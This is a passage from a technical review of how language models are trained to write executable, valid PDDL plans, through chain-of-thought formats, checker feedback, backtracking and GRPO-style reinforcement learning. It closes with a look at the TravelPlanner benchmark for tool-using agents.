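| Plans only | 34.8 | 42.3 | 0 | 20.1 |
| Shuffling | 35.0 | 48.3 | 0 | 75.5 |
| Shuffling and Goal CoT | 12.1 | 18.7 | 5.5 | 53.4 |
| Shuffling and State CoT | 29.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shuffling and both | 23.8 | 39.3 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no shuffling | 41.5 | 51.3 | 12.5 | 23.0 |

Every version produced valid plans for at least 96% of the problems with familiar domains and lengths, so reasoning could improve those results very little. On problems with misleading names, every version scored zero on both measures. The model trained on plans alone often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains.

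State CoT had its clearest effect on the unseen domains, where it raised the share of executable plans from 75.5% to 100%. Shuffling had already produced a bigger rise, from 20.1% to 75.5%, without any reasoning. State CoT left the share of valid plans, which must also reach the goal, at zero.

On longer plans, State CoT lowered executability from 48.3% to 43.0% and validity from 35.0% to 29.5%. The abstract's general claim that chain of thought makes plans more executable therefore holds for new domains but not for longer plans. Differences of a few points deserve some caution because the reported results are inconsistent. The plans-only model's executability on longer problems averages 46.4% across the separate figures for the eight domains, but is listed as 42.3% in the comparison table.

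Goal CoT did the most harm on longer plans, where validity fell to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues found that the model tended to estimate distances within the range it had seen in training. If it starts a 30-action problem by writing "16", its plan will be far too short. They also write that Goal CoT showed "no improvement whatsoever" outside the training distribution, but their own table shows that it made 5.5% of plans valid on the unseen domains, about 22 problems out of 400, where shuffling alone solved none. The gain disappeared when they added State CoT, so it may not be robust, but it is the only success on these domains without reinforcement learning.

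### Supplying the first fifteen actions

Longer problems differ from the training problems in plan length and often in the number of objects. To see how much length mattered, Huang and colleagues gave the models the first 15 actions of a correct plan for each longer problem and asked them to finish it. This left 2 to 17 actions to complete, and nearly all of these remaining lengths were within the range of the training plans.

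When given half the plan, the model with both kinds of reasoning went from 23.8% valid plans to 54.2%, and from last place to first among the versions in this test. Any model should do better with that help, so the change in rank is more informative than the rise in valid plans. It suggests that the reasoning helped for about as many steps as the model had practised, and hurt beyond that.

But 54.2% is still far below the same model's 98.7% on ordinary problems of familiar length. To continue a plan, the model must work out where every object is after 15 actions, and neither format trains it to write that down. PDDL-Instruct, by contrast, includes the current state in every step.

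Learning to flag wrong actions did not close the gap either, since a model can recognise that an action is wrong without being able to identify the right one. The version described earlier, which recognised about 98% of inserted errors but did not produce more valid plans, used only shuffling and flagging. When Huang and colleagues added both kinds of reasoning, the model recognised 99.2% of the errors, and 90.5% of its flags were correct. Only 25.9% of its longer plans were valid, compared with 32.6% for the version without the reasoning.

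### A reward for partly matching a plan

The same experiments included a small amount of reinforcement learning, using a method called RLOO that scores a whole plan at once instead of token by token. Huang and colleagues considered a reward for valid plans alone too sparse, since a model that rarely succeeds would rarely learn anything. They therefore gave partial credit for matching a stretch of the reference plan:

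R = 1 if the plan is valid; otherwise R = (length of the longest matching stretch) / (length of the reference plan).

If the reference plan is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the model writes A, B, B, C, E, F, G, the longest stretch they share is E, F, G, so this invalid plan gets a reward of 3/7.

This partial credit measures resemblance to a reference plan, so plans that fail in different ways can get the same score. In the three-block problem, the plan "pick up B, stack B on C" matches the last two of the solution's four actions and gets 2/4, although its first action is impossible. The unfinished plan "unstack A from B, put down A" also gets 2/4, but both of its actions are legal. A plan that differs from the reference and makes one late mistake might get almost nothing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards a single reference plan and suggest comparing with several.

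They used reinforcement learning to train the plans-only model further on a tenth of the longer problems, then tested it on the rest. Validity rose from 34.8% to 41.5% and executability from 42.3% to 51.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same extra problems raised validity to 37.7%, so a good part of the improvement came from practice on longer problems. The remaining 3.8 points are about twice the expected standard error for some 1,440 test problems, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning probably helped, but the margin is too small to be sure.

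When whole plans were rewarded, only 23.0% of plans on the unseen domains were executable, but 12.5% were valid, so more than half of the executable plans reached the goal. With State CoT, all the plans were executable but none reached the goal. Rewarding whole plans seems to have taught the model something about reaching goals that predicting preconditions and effects did not. Combining the reward with error flagging worked less well on the longer problems, where 36.3% of plans were valid. Huang and colleagues suspect that allowing the model to retry actions gave it too many possibilities to explore.

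These are older results from a small model, so they are weak evidence of what current frontier models can do. The experiments are still useful because they vary the written reasoning while keeping the base model the same, and they report executability separately from validity.

### PDDL-Instruct

Verma and colleagues assume that models need training in checking plans before they can reason well about them. In the first phase of PDDL-Instruct, the model gets a problem with a finished plan and learns to explain why each action is or isn't possible. Some plans contain deliberate errors, such as ignoring a precondition, applying an effect incorrectly, changing facts that the action should leave alone, or missing the goal.

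At least one of the sample explanations is wrong. For the goal "A on B and B on C", it rejects a bad plan and recommends picking up A, stacking it on B, and picking up B. The last action is impossible because A is now on B. One sample can't show how common such errors were in the training data, but VAL would have caught this one.

In the second phase, the model writes its own plans in the format above, and VAL checks them. Each round of training then has two stages. The first concerns individual steps, with the loss

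L = d(s, s*) + 0.1 × f,

where s is the state the model wrote after an action, s* is the correct one, and d counts the facts that appear in only one of them. The feedback term f is 0 for a valid action, 1 for an unmet precondition or a misapplied effect, and 1.5 for failing to achieve the goal. Suppose the model unstacks A from B, forgets that B is now clear, and still lists the hand as empty. Two facts are wrong, so the loss is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. An unmet precondition with otherwise perfect bookkeeping costs only 0.1. The formula thus puts far more weight on tracking the state than on choosing legal actions.

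The second stage concerns the whole plan. It adds a term that measures how well the model predicted VAL's verdict, and a penalty of 2 if VAL rejects the plan. The cycle of planning, checking and training repeats for 10 or 15 rounds. During the final test, VAL marks the plans but the model gets no feedback.

These formulas cannot be the whole implementation, because neither a count of wrong facts in generated text nor a fixed penalty provides a gradient for updating the weights. The method also needs access to the weights, which OpenAI has not released for GPT-4, one of the two models in the experiments. Verma and colleagues say their access to GPT-4 was limited. The results for Llama-3-8B, an open model, are easier to interpret.

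Each domain had 100 test problems. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with unrelated names for its facts and actions. These are the percentages of valid plans with 15 rounds in the second phase:

| Model and domain | Untrained | Phase 1 only | Phase 2 only | Both, binary feedback | Both, detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Blocksworld | 28 | 78 | 72 | 89 | 94 |
| Llama-3, Mystery Blocksworld | 1 | 32 | 17 | 49 | 64 |
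| Llama-3, Logistics | 11 | 23 | 45 | 72 | 79 |
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 35 | 41 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 3 | 17 | 19 | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-4, Logistics | 6 | 27 | 51 | 69 | 78 |

Both phases contributed, and detailed feedback beat binary feedback in all six rows, even with only 10 rounds. In the sample prompts, even the binary feedback includes VAL's simulation log and identifies the action that failed. The detailed feedback adds advice on which fact to make true and an explanation of each action. Verma and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback makes better use of the extra rounds, but in their table, going from 10 to 15 rounds added an average of 4.5 points with detailed feedback and 5.5 with binary.

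The PDDL-Instruct experiment doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed, because it has no version that gets the same feedback but writes only plans. Fine-tuning on plans alone can also produce high scores. The Qwen2-7B model that wrote no reasoning solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems and all of the Logistics problems when their plans were of familiar length. The test problems differ, so this doesn't show that plain fine-tuning is better than PDDL-Instruct, but PDDL-Instruct's 94% on Blocksworld need not come from reasoning.

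The evidence for transfer to new domains is also weak. Verma and colleagues say the final test uses "new, unseen planning domains and problems", but it covers only the three domains in the table. Their main text does not name the training domains, and the sample training prompts come from Blocksworld. They cite the improvement in all three domains as evidence that the method works in general. If the training data included those domains, the results show that a model can be taught a procedure for each of them, but not that it can plan in a domain it has never practised. They also report no executability figures and no separate test on longer plans.

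Verma and colleagues suggest that checking each step with VAL protects against unfaithful reasoning. These checks can catch false steps during training, but not correct steps that the plan doesn't depend on.

### Training on failed branches

All these methods train the model mostly on plans written in order, from the first action to the last. In the 2024 experiments with inserted errors, the model dropped each error immediately, but real mistakes may only show up later. In the three-block problem, a model might unstack A from B, stack A on C, and pick up B. The fourth action, stacking B on C, would then be illegal because the unhelpful second action put A there.

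In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) train models on such failures. Their system, Pyligent, implements a 2025 theory by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, who argue that a learner can search efficiently if it sometimes proposes a correct next step and can return to the last point from which a solution is still possible.

The model first learns from correct solutions. It then tries several continuations from points along these solutions, and a checker labels the results. The model learns how to continue from the successful branches, and learns from the failed ones when to stop, which earlier step to return to, and why. In the case above, it would learn to return to the point just after unstacking A. Training starts near the end of each solution, where few steps remain, and gradually moves the starting point back.

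When the trained model plans, it can continue, finish or backtrack. If it backtracks, the surrounding program deletes the abandoned steps from the text the model reads, so they never appear in the final plan. In some versions the program leaves a short note about what failed, which helps the model avoid the same mistake. (Other researchers have trained models on the complete search records of algorithms such as A*.)

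For the Blocksworld test, Beresnev and colleagues generated problems with 3 to 12 blocks and solved them with a conventional planner. They trained Qwen3-4B on 3,035 problems whose solutions had at most 16 actions, then tested it on 2,740 problems with solutions of up to 42 actions. They used VAL to check the final plans. Averaged over three runs, the model solved 50.4% of the test problems after Pyligent training and 29.4% after fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. Without training it solved none. The abstract reports a gain of 13 percentage points, but these figures differ by 21.

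Backtracking explains only a small part of the gain. About a quarter of the test problems were solved only by the Pyligent model, and just over 11% of those solutions, or about 3% of all the problems, involved a backtrack. Backtracking mattered more on the hardest problems, accounting for roughly half of the few successes at 28 actions.

The rest of the improvement must come from something else in the training. Pyligent gives the model additional successful branches as well as failures, and it alternates between exploring and training. To separate these effects on 4×4 Sudoku, Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model once on all the data Pyligent had collected. With one way of exploring, this copy solved 69% of a mixed set of puzzles, compared with 65% for training on correct solutions and 82% for the full process. So most of the gain over training on correct solutions came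 from repeating the cycle. They report no such comparison for Blocksworld.

In one version of the Sudoku tests, the model also explained in words why each digit belonged in its cell. It was trained on explanations that a larger model had written and nobody had checked. With explanations, the full Pyligent model's score on the mixed puzzles dropped from 82% to 58%, and the score of the model trained only on correct solutions dropped from 65% to 31%. Sudoku isn't a planning task in the PDDL sense, but it has strict constraints and a perfect checker, and here the extra reasoning made the output less feasible.

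Better recovery did not always lead to more solutions. When Beresnev and colleagues trained models longer on failed Sudoku branches, the models chose better points to return to but usually solved fewer puzzles. After returning to the right point, a model still has to find a better way forward.

Backtracking worked best in a task with hidden paths, where a model sees only the exits from its current position. Success rose from 3.8% to 76.5%. A wrong turn in this task eventually leads to a dead end, where the model can recognize that it must go back. In Blocksworld, every legal move can be undone, so a bad choice never makes the goal unreachable. The model can keep making unhelpful moves for a long time without reaching an impossible action that would reveal the mistake.

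### When writing out the state helps

The probability that a plan is valid is a product of two factors:

P(valid) = P(executable) × P(goal reached, given that the plan is executable).

Writing out preconditions and effects mainly helps with the first factor. The best evidence is the 2024 test on unseen domains, where the model had a description of the rules but had not trained on them, and the plans were no longer than those in training. Spelling out what an action requires may have kept the model from using actions suited to another domain. This pattern is also consistent with the later ACPBench-Hard results.

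The benefit disappeared on longer plans. The model can make an error in each note, and with State CoT it must reconstruct the current state from everything it has written so far. Writing the full state at each step, as PDDL-Instruct does, should make this easier as long as the states are correct. But an error in one state carries into the next, and the published tests don't show how many steps the model can complete before making one.

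A model that tracks the state perfectly may still not choose actions that lead to the goal. An action's preconditions depend only on the current state, and several actions usually meet theirs. In the three-block problem, the hand can begin by unstacking A or picking up C, since both actions meet their preconditions. To prefer unstacking A, the model needs some idea of what has to happen before B can go on C. It might get this from a reliable estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, a general method such as putting all the blocks on the table first, or training that rewards reaching the goal. Without one of these, it could keep picking up C and putting it down until it ran out of tokens, even if every state it wrote was correct.

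## Reinforcement learning with a plan checker as the reward

A model can train without reference plans if a plan checker's result is the outcome reward. Recent work of this kind often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems.

### One GRPO update

For each problem, the model writes several plans, choosing its tokens with some randomness so that the plans differ. The checker scores each plan, and the training program compares the scores within the group:

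Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of plan i, r̄ is the mean reward of the group and s is its standard deviation. The result, Aᵢ, is the plan's advantage. The program then adjusts the model's weights to increase

(1/G) × Σᵢ Aᵢ log π(yᵢ | x),

where G is the number of plans and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes plan yᵢ when given problem x. Plans with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model, and it usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as the KL penalty.

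The three-block problem (A on B, B and C on the table, the goal B on C) can serve as an example. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, give a valid plan a reward of 1.0, an executable plan that misses the goal 0.1, and a plan with an unmet precondition −0.1. Suppose the model writes one plan of each kind:

| Plan | Checker's result | Reward | Advantage |
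|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B; put down A; pick up B; stack B on C | Valid | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| Unstack A from B; put down A | Executable, goal not reached | 0.1 | −0.49 |
| Pick up B; stack B on C | Unmet precondition | −0.1 | −0.91 |

The mean reward is 0.333 and the standard deviation is 0.478, so the first advantage is (1.0 − 0.333) / 0.478 = 1.39. The 2024 reward for matching part of a reference plan would have given both failures the same score.

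The program applies a plan's advantage to all of its tokens, including those for correct actions. But the first two plans begin with the same two actions, so the update raises the probability of those actions with a weight of 1.39 and lowers it with a weight of 0.49, for a net increase. Only the second plan made the mistake of stopping, so nothing offsets the decrease in the probability of stopping. Comparing plans therefore gives the model some information about where a plan went wrong, even though the checker gave only one number per plan. If the model writes a trace first, its tokens get the same advantage as the plan, whether or not the trace is correct.

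Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. If the three rewards were 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, the advantages would be 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The best plan in this group does no more than avoid illegal actions, yet it gets a slightly larger advantage than the valid plan in the table.

### Why training needs a warm start

If every plan in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It doesn't matter whether all the plans were valid or all of them failed. Suppose the reward is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, and each plan is valid with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a group with equal rewards is then

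p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With p at 1% and three plans per group, 97% of groups are useless. Sampling eight plans per group only lowers this to 92%. With p at 50%, 25% of groups are useless with three plans per group, and under 1% are with eight.

For this reason, researchers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on reference plans. Belcamino and colleagues found that rewards were extremely sparse when they started from the pretrained model, so they first fine-tuned it for one epoch (one pass through the training examples), after which 51.9% of its plans were valid. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 0% to 2% for two pretrained models in four domains. In one domain, all of Llama-8B's plans failed in the same way, with format errors, so partial credit for better failures would not have helped there.

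Belcamino and colleagues list a "top-k" value of 1 for sampling, which can't be right as stated. That setting normally means that the model always picks the most likely token, so it would write the same plan three times and learn nothing. Since their model did improve, the setting must have had some other meaning or value.

A warm start doesn't remove the problem for good, because groups become uniform again as the model improves. *RAGEN* (2025) studied language models that act over several turns in small games. Performance often collapsed during training, and the spread of rewards tended to fall first. As a remedy, the study tested training only on the problems whose rewards varied most. With PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate future reward, keeping three quarters of the attempts delayed the collapse on one game from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented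 it. The benefit was modest with GRPO.

### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino and colleagues built a dataset of 40,000 examples from ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each example consisted of a domain, a problem and a plan that VAL had accepted. They used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and tested the model on 100 new problems per domain. They also tested it on 500 problems from two domains absent from training, Rover and Briefcase. These are the percentages of valid plans in the familiar domains, with four of the ten shown separately:

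| Training | All ten | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Satellite | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plans, 1 epoch | 62.0 | 96 | 86 | 6 | 10 |
| Reference plans, 3 epochs | 82.9 | 90 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Renamed symbols, 3 epochs | 71.4 | 100 | 0 | 13 | 45 |
| Compact format, 3 epochs | 72.2 | 4 | 99 | 16 | 62 |
| Compact format, 1 epoch, then 1 epoch of GRPO | 78.1 | 92 | 98 | 34 | 14 |

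Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave the best result, 82.9%. The version trained with the checker's reward reached 80.1% halfway through its epoch of GRPO and finished at 78.1%. It was at a disadvantage because it used a compact plan format without time stamps or brackets, which had lowered the supervised score to 72.2%. Its final score was 5.9 points higher than that.

The gain comes entirely from Blocksworld. Over the other nine domains, the model trained with GRPO averaged 76.6%, compared with 79.8% for the supervised model with the compact format. The Blocksworld scores are also erratic. The ordinary supervised model scored 96%, 50% and 90% there after its first, second and third epochs, so the 4% score may partly depend on when training stopped. All of these results come from single runs. GRPO leveled off in fewer epochs but took no less time, because each epoch took about five times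 as long.

Renaming also had less effect than the averages suggest. Belcamino and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects in both training and testing, using different names for each problem. This lowered performance by 11.5 points on average, and Maintenance alone accounts for 9.8 of those points. In Blocksworld the model did slightly better without meaningful names. The experiment can't show whether performance on Maintenance fell so much because the names had lost their meaning or because they changed from problem to problem.

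No version of the model wrote a valid plan in the two new domains. The plans generally had correct syntax and few unmet preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. This resembles the 2024 results with State CoT, where every plan in the unseen domains was executable but none reached the goal. GRPO directly rewards reaching the goal, but the model could earn that reward only in the ten training domains.

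Oddly, a syntax error scores 0.0, which is better than the −0.1 for a well-formed plan with an unmet precondition. If the model's plan is valid with probability p and otherwise breaks a precondition, its expected reward is p − 0.1(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 9%. On problems that hard, malformed text would earn more on average than an attempt at a full plan. A single legal action earns 0.1, which is more than the attempt earns on average until p reaches about 18%.

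GRPO's normalisation can make this worse. In a group with rewards of 0.0, −0.1 and −0.1, the standard formula gives the malformed plan, which scored 0.0, an advantage of 1.41. We don't know how often this happened, or whether it is related to the 14% on Parking. The warm start probably limited the effect, since most of the model's plans were well formed after it.

The model in these experiments writes only a plan, without a reasoning trace. Any improvement from GRPO therefore came without one, and the failure in new domains isn't evidence against traces. Many reasoning models combine reinforcement learning with long traces, so it is easy to credit one with the effect of the other.

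### Exploration and loss of variety

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why trying out plans might work better than copying them in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, where each node is a state and each edge is a legal move. The model reads a start and a goal and writes a path one node at a time. They assume its choice of the next node depends only on the goal and the current node, which was approximately true of the small transformers they trained.

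Under this assumption, they prove that supervised training leads to

P(next node is k | goal t, current node u) = N(t, u, k) / Σⱼ N(t, u, j),

where N(t, u, k) counts how often the training paths to t go from u to k. If nine training paths to t go from u to v and one goes from u to w, the model will choose v 90% of the time. If no training path to t passes through u, the formula doesn't apply and any choice fits the data equally well. The model may have seen elsewhere that u leads to v and that v leads to t, but nothing in its training makes it combine the two facts. Wang and colleagues call solutions of this kind spurious because they depend on which nodes appeared together rather than on how the graph is connected.

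They then consider policy gradients, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. With a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, the loss is the same as the supervised loss on the valid paths the model has just generated. The advantage over supervised training must therefore come from the data. As the model explores, it finds valid paths that were not in the original set and trains on those too. In experiments on a random graph with 100 nodes, further supervised training on the same paths lowered accuracy on new pairs of start and goal, while policy gradients raised it.

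The model also loses variety. If two routes are equally good but the model happens to sample the first more often, training makes that route more likely, so the model samples it even more often next time. Wang and colleagues prove that this drift continues, on average, even after every path the model writes is valid. In their experiments, the model ended up producing a single path for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs fell as variety disappeared.

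This last part of the proof doesn't apply to GRPO, because it assumes a reward of 1 for every valid path with nothing subtracted. In GRPO, a group of valid plans with equal rewards produces no update, so the drift stops once all the plans are valid. Variety can still shrink before that point, when a group contains both valid and invalid plans and training reinforces only the valid ones in that group.

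A KL penalty preserves some variety. With a penalty of strength λ, the final probability of choosing node k is either zero or proportional to

q₀(k) × exp(p(k) / λ),

where q₀(k) is the starting model's probability and p(k) is the chance that choosing k leads to a valid path. Two nodes that are equally likely to succeed keep their original ratio, so neither crowds out the other. But the penalty also protects bad habits. Suppose the starting model chooses the only correct node 10% of the time and a useless one 90% of the time. With λ = 1, training raises the correct choice to only 23%, while with λ = 0.1 it reaches over 99.9%.

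Wang and colleagues prefer Q-learning, which trains the model to estimate the future reward of each possible next node. When they rewarded only complete valid paths, the estimates lost all useful information and accuracy fell to nearly zero. Training worked when they gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracted 1 for every illegal move. The value of a next node then converges to 1 if the move is legal and the goal is reachable from there, to 0 if only one of these is true, and to −1 if neither is. All good moves end up with the same value, so the model can still produce a variety of paths. The method can also learn from paths that an older version of the model produced.

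These values don't help choose between legal moves in Blocksworld. Every move there can be undone, so every legal move gets a value of 1, and picking up C gets the same value as taking A off B. One of the proofs assumes a graph without cycles, where this can't happen because a path never returns to an earlier state. The usual way to favour shorter paths is a discount, which makes later rewards worth less, but Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't include one.

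Their Blocksworld experiment doesn't test this. It represents each of the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks as one token. All pairs of arrangements appear in the training data, and the experiment measures how well the model's weights encode which moves are legal, not plan accuracy. Supervised training missed some rarer moves, policy gradients captured more, and Q-learning captured nearly all of them. These results support one point of the theory. But the model never has to work out whether a block is clear, since it only learns which of the 73 tokens may follow which. With ten blocks, this representation would need almost 59 million tokens.

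The theory is at least compatible with the failure in Rover and Briefcase. Exploration lets a model find new paths in the graph it is already training on. A new domain is a different graph, and the theory gives no reason to expect the model to find paths in it.

### Graded rewards for safe plans

Fan and colleagues apply GRPO to robot plans that must also respect safety rules. PDDL3, an extension of PDDL, can express rules about the whole course of a plan, such as "no block may ever be on top of a fragile block" or "the worker may enter the tool shed at most once". VAL rejects a plan that breaks such a rule, even if the plan meets every precondition and reaches the goal.

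They give partial credit that depends on the kind of failure and on how far the plan got:

| Result | Reward | What raises it within the range |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and safe | 1.0 | – |
| Goal not reached | −0.4 to −0.1 | A larger share of the goal conditions met |
| Unmet precondition | −0.6 to −0.3 | A later first error |
| Safety violation | −0.9 to −0.6 | A later first error |
| Format error | −1.0 | – |

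Malformed plans now receive the lowest reward, which avoids the odd incentive described above. The program measures how late an error comes by dividing the error's position by the length of a reference plan. If it divided by the length of the model's own plan, the model could raise its score by writing a shorter plan.

Fan and colleagues say that a more serious failure always scores lower than a less serious one, but their published reward ranges for unmet preconditions and missed goals overlap. In the three-block problem, the plan "unstack A from B, stack A on C, pick up B, stack B on C" fails at its fourth action, which is illegal because A is on C. The reference plan also has four actions, so the failed plan gets −0.3, the highest reward in the range for unmet preconditions. The legal plan "unstack A from B, put down A" meets none of the goal conditions and gets −0.4, although Fan and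 colleagues rank a missed goal as less serious than an unmet precondition. Two more actions would complete this plan.

They trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-8B on four domains and tested them on 50 new problems in each. Averaged over the domains, the results in percent are:

| Model and stage | Success | Unmet precondition | Safety violation | Goal not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, supervised | 87.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
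| Qwen3-14B, then GRPO | 95.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 72.0 | 18.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama-8B, then GRPO | 85.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Supervised training produced most of the improvement, since both models began near zero. GRPO then removed more than half of the remaining failures for Qwen3-14B and nearly half for Llama-8B. Safety violations fell most sharply, which is consistent with a reward that ranks them as the worst failure of a well-formed plan. However, the comparison is between stages of training, so a simple reward for valid plans or further supervised training might have done as well. The problems are also small, with at most six blocks.

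All four test domains were also in the training data, although Fan and colleagues describe these results as generalisation across domains. The results therefore don't conflict with the 0% that Belcamino and colleagues found in new domains. The claim to outperform frontier models is based on a comparison with GPT-5 Nano, a small model that had no training on the task. In a separate test, the larger GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems, which were deliberately harder than those used for the trained models.

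The checker is also useful after training, provided the model is able to write a good plan. When Fan and colleagues let Qwen3-14B try again after each rejected plan, the success rate of the version trained with GRPO rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. The pretrained version reached only 25% with the same retries, and 0% in two of the domains.

Here, too, the models write no reasoning. The instructions demand a list of actions and forbid any explanation.

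### The same training with and without a trace

To find out what a trace adds to reinforcement learning, one would train the same model twice on the same problems and reward, letting it reason in only one run. There seems to be no published experiment that does this for PDDL plans scored by a checker. The closest comparisons involve games and simulated robots, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again, so it doesn't have to produce a whole feasible plan in advance.

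*RAGEN* compares models trained with and without reasoning on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model with reasoning solved 21.5% of the test puzzles, and the model without it solved 20.7%. On puzzles with different symbols for the walls and boxes, the model without reasoning did better, solving 26.2% against 18.8%. With 256 puzzles, this difference is about two standard errors, so it could be chance.

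The traces also got shorter, and in Sokoban their average length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. The researchers suspect that rewarding only the outcome doesn't separate coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error, and they found examples of incoherent reasoning that earned high rewards. Reasoning did help in a much simpler task, choosing between two options with different payoffs, where accuracy was 100% with reasoning and 81% without.

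A second experiment gave very different results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters that sees its surroundings as images. They used PPO and varied what the model had to write before acting. These are its success rates in percent:

| Task | Before training | Trained without reasoning | Trained with free reasoning | Trained to describe the state and predict the next one |
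|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 14 | 57 | 57 | 61 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 14 | 9 | 68 | 71 |
| Finding objects in a 3D scene | 24 | 0 | 67 | 79 |
| Controlling a robot arm | 0 | 0 | 66 | 91 |

In three of the four tasks, reasoning seems to have allowed the model to succeed where it otherwise failed almost completely. But a score of 0% after training, when the untrained model scored 24%, suggests that the training run broke down. Without reasoning, the model may have succeeded so rarely at first that training had almost nothing to reinforce. In that case, the trace mattered because it produced the first successes, and a supervised warm start might have done the same.

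Other results from the experiment also suggest that training was fragile. When the model had to describe the current state but not predict the next one, it scored 74% at finding objects but 0% with the robot arm, where it had reached 66% with free reasoning. Describing the state probably doesn't make a robot arm impossible to control, so the 0% is more likely to reflect a problem in training.

*VAGEN* and *RAGEN* both found that free reasoning made almost no difference in Sokoban. Sokoban is probably the closest of these tasks to classical planning, since a box pushed into a corner can't be pulled out. But both experiments used vision or short interactive games, and a trace may matter more when the model must write 30 actions without feedback between them.

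*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) separates the effect of earlier training from the effect of reasoning in a toy grid world without language. Two agents had earlier training and two started from scratch, and one agent in each pair could take "thinking" steps. The agent with both learned fastest. The agents that started from scratch learned nothing, with or without thinking steps, because rewards were too rare.

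### New ability or better odds

Reinforcement learning could raise a planner's score by enabling it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these by measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the original model matches the trained one when both get many attempts, training has mainly improved reliability on problems the original could already solve.

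In mathematics, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with few samples, but that the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. The loss of variety that Wang and colleagues describe would explain this, since a model that always tries the same approach gains little from more samples.

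*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications for computer programs, found the opposite. With 256 samples, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of the problems, and the supervised model it started from solved 85.7%. The reinforcement-learning model alone solved 33 problems, and the starting model alone solved one. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might solve some of those 33 with more samples.

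Nobody seems to have published a test that samples hundreds of plans per problem from a planner trained on a checker's reward, although VAL could easily score them. Belcamino and colleagues generated one plan per problem, with almost no randomness. On Satellite, GRPO raised the score to 34%, while three epochs of supervised training had reached 16%. The supervised model might have solved the extra problems with more attempts, or they may have been beyond its ability. For Rover and Briefcase, the model would first need to find some valid plans to reinforce, and it had found none in 500 problems.

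## Reinforcement learning for agents that plan with tools

In the PDDL experiments, the model had all the facts before it wrote its plan. Someone planning a trip first has to find out which flights exist, what hotels cost and how many nights they require guests to book. A language model can do this if it can call search programs, known as tools, and read what they return. Researchers usually call such a model an agent.

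When agents plan with tools, the reward comes late in the run. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,198 successful runs of a travel-planning agent as training examples. The average run had 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens, of which the itinerary took up only about 1,200. Because GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage, a sensible flight search can become less likely when the agent later picks the wrong hotel.

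Tool calls also split the reasoning trace into pieces. Most travel-planning agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought, calls a tool, reads the reply, and repeats until it is ready to write the itinerary.

### One missing cuisine

The standard test is TravelPlanner, which Jian Xie and colleagues released in 2024. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days in the United States, 1,000 of them reserved for testing. The tools search a fixed database of nearly four million records, mostly flights. Every request has at least one solution, but GPT-4-Turbo solved 0.6% of the test requests when the benchmark came out.

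Eight "commonsense" constraints apply to every trip, although the request doesn't mention them. Up to five "hard" constraints come from the user. Wu and colleagues published a run in which one of their trained agents planned three days in Charleston for two people from New York. The travelers had $1,600, wanted a room that was not shared and allowed smoking, and asked for French, Mediterranean, Mexican and Chinese food.

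| Type | Constraint | The Charleston itinerary |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Everything exists in the database | All names come from the search results |
| Commonsense | No key information is missing | Has flights, a room, meals and an attraction |
| Commonsense | Activities are in the day's city | All are in Charleston |
| Commonsense | The route makes sense | New York, Charleston, New York |
| Commonsense | No restaurant appears twice | Four different restaurants |
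| Commonsense | No attraction appears twice | One attraction |
| Commonsense | Types of transport don't conflict | Flights both ways |
| Commonsense | The stay meets the hotel's minimum | Two nights, with a minimum of two |
| Hard | Budget | $1,352 of $1,600 |
| Hard | Room rule | Smoking allowed |
| Hard | Room type | Private room |
| Hard | Cuisine | No Chinese restaurant |
| Hard | Transport | No restriction requested |

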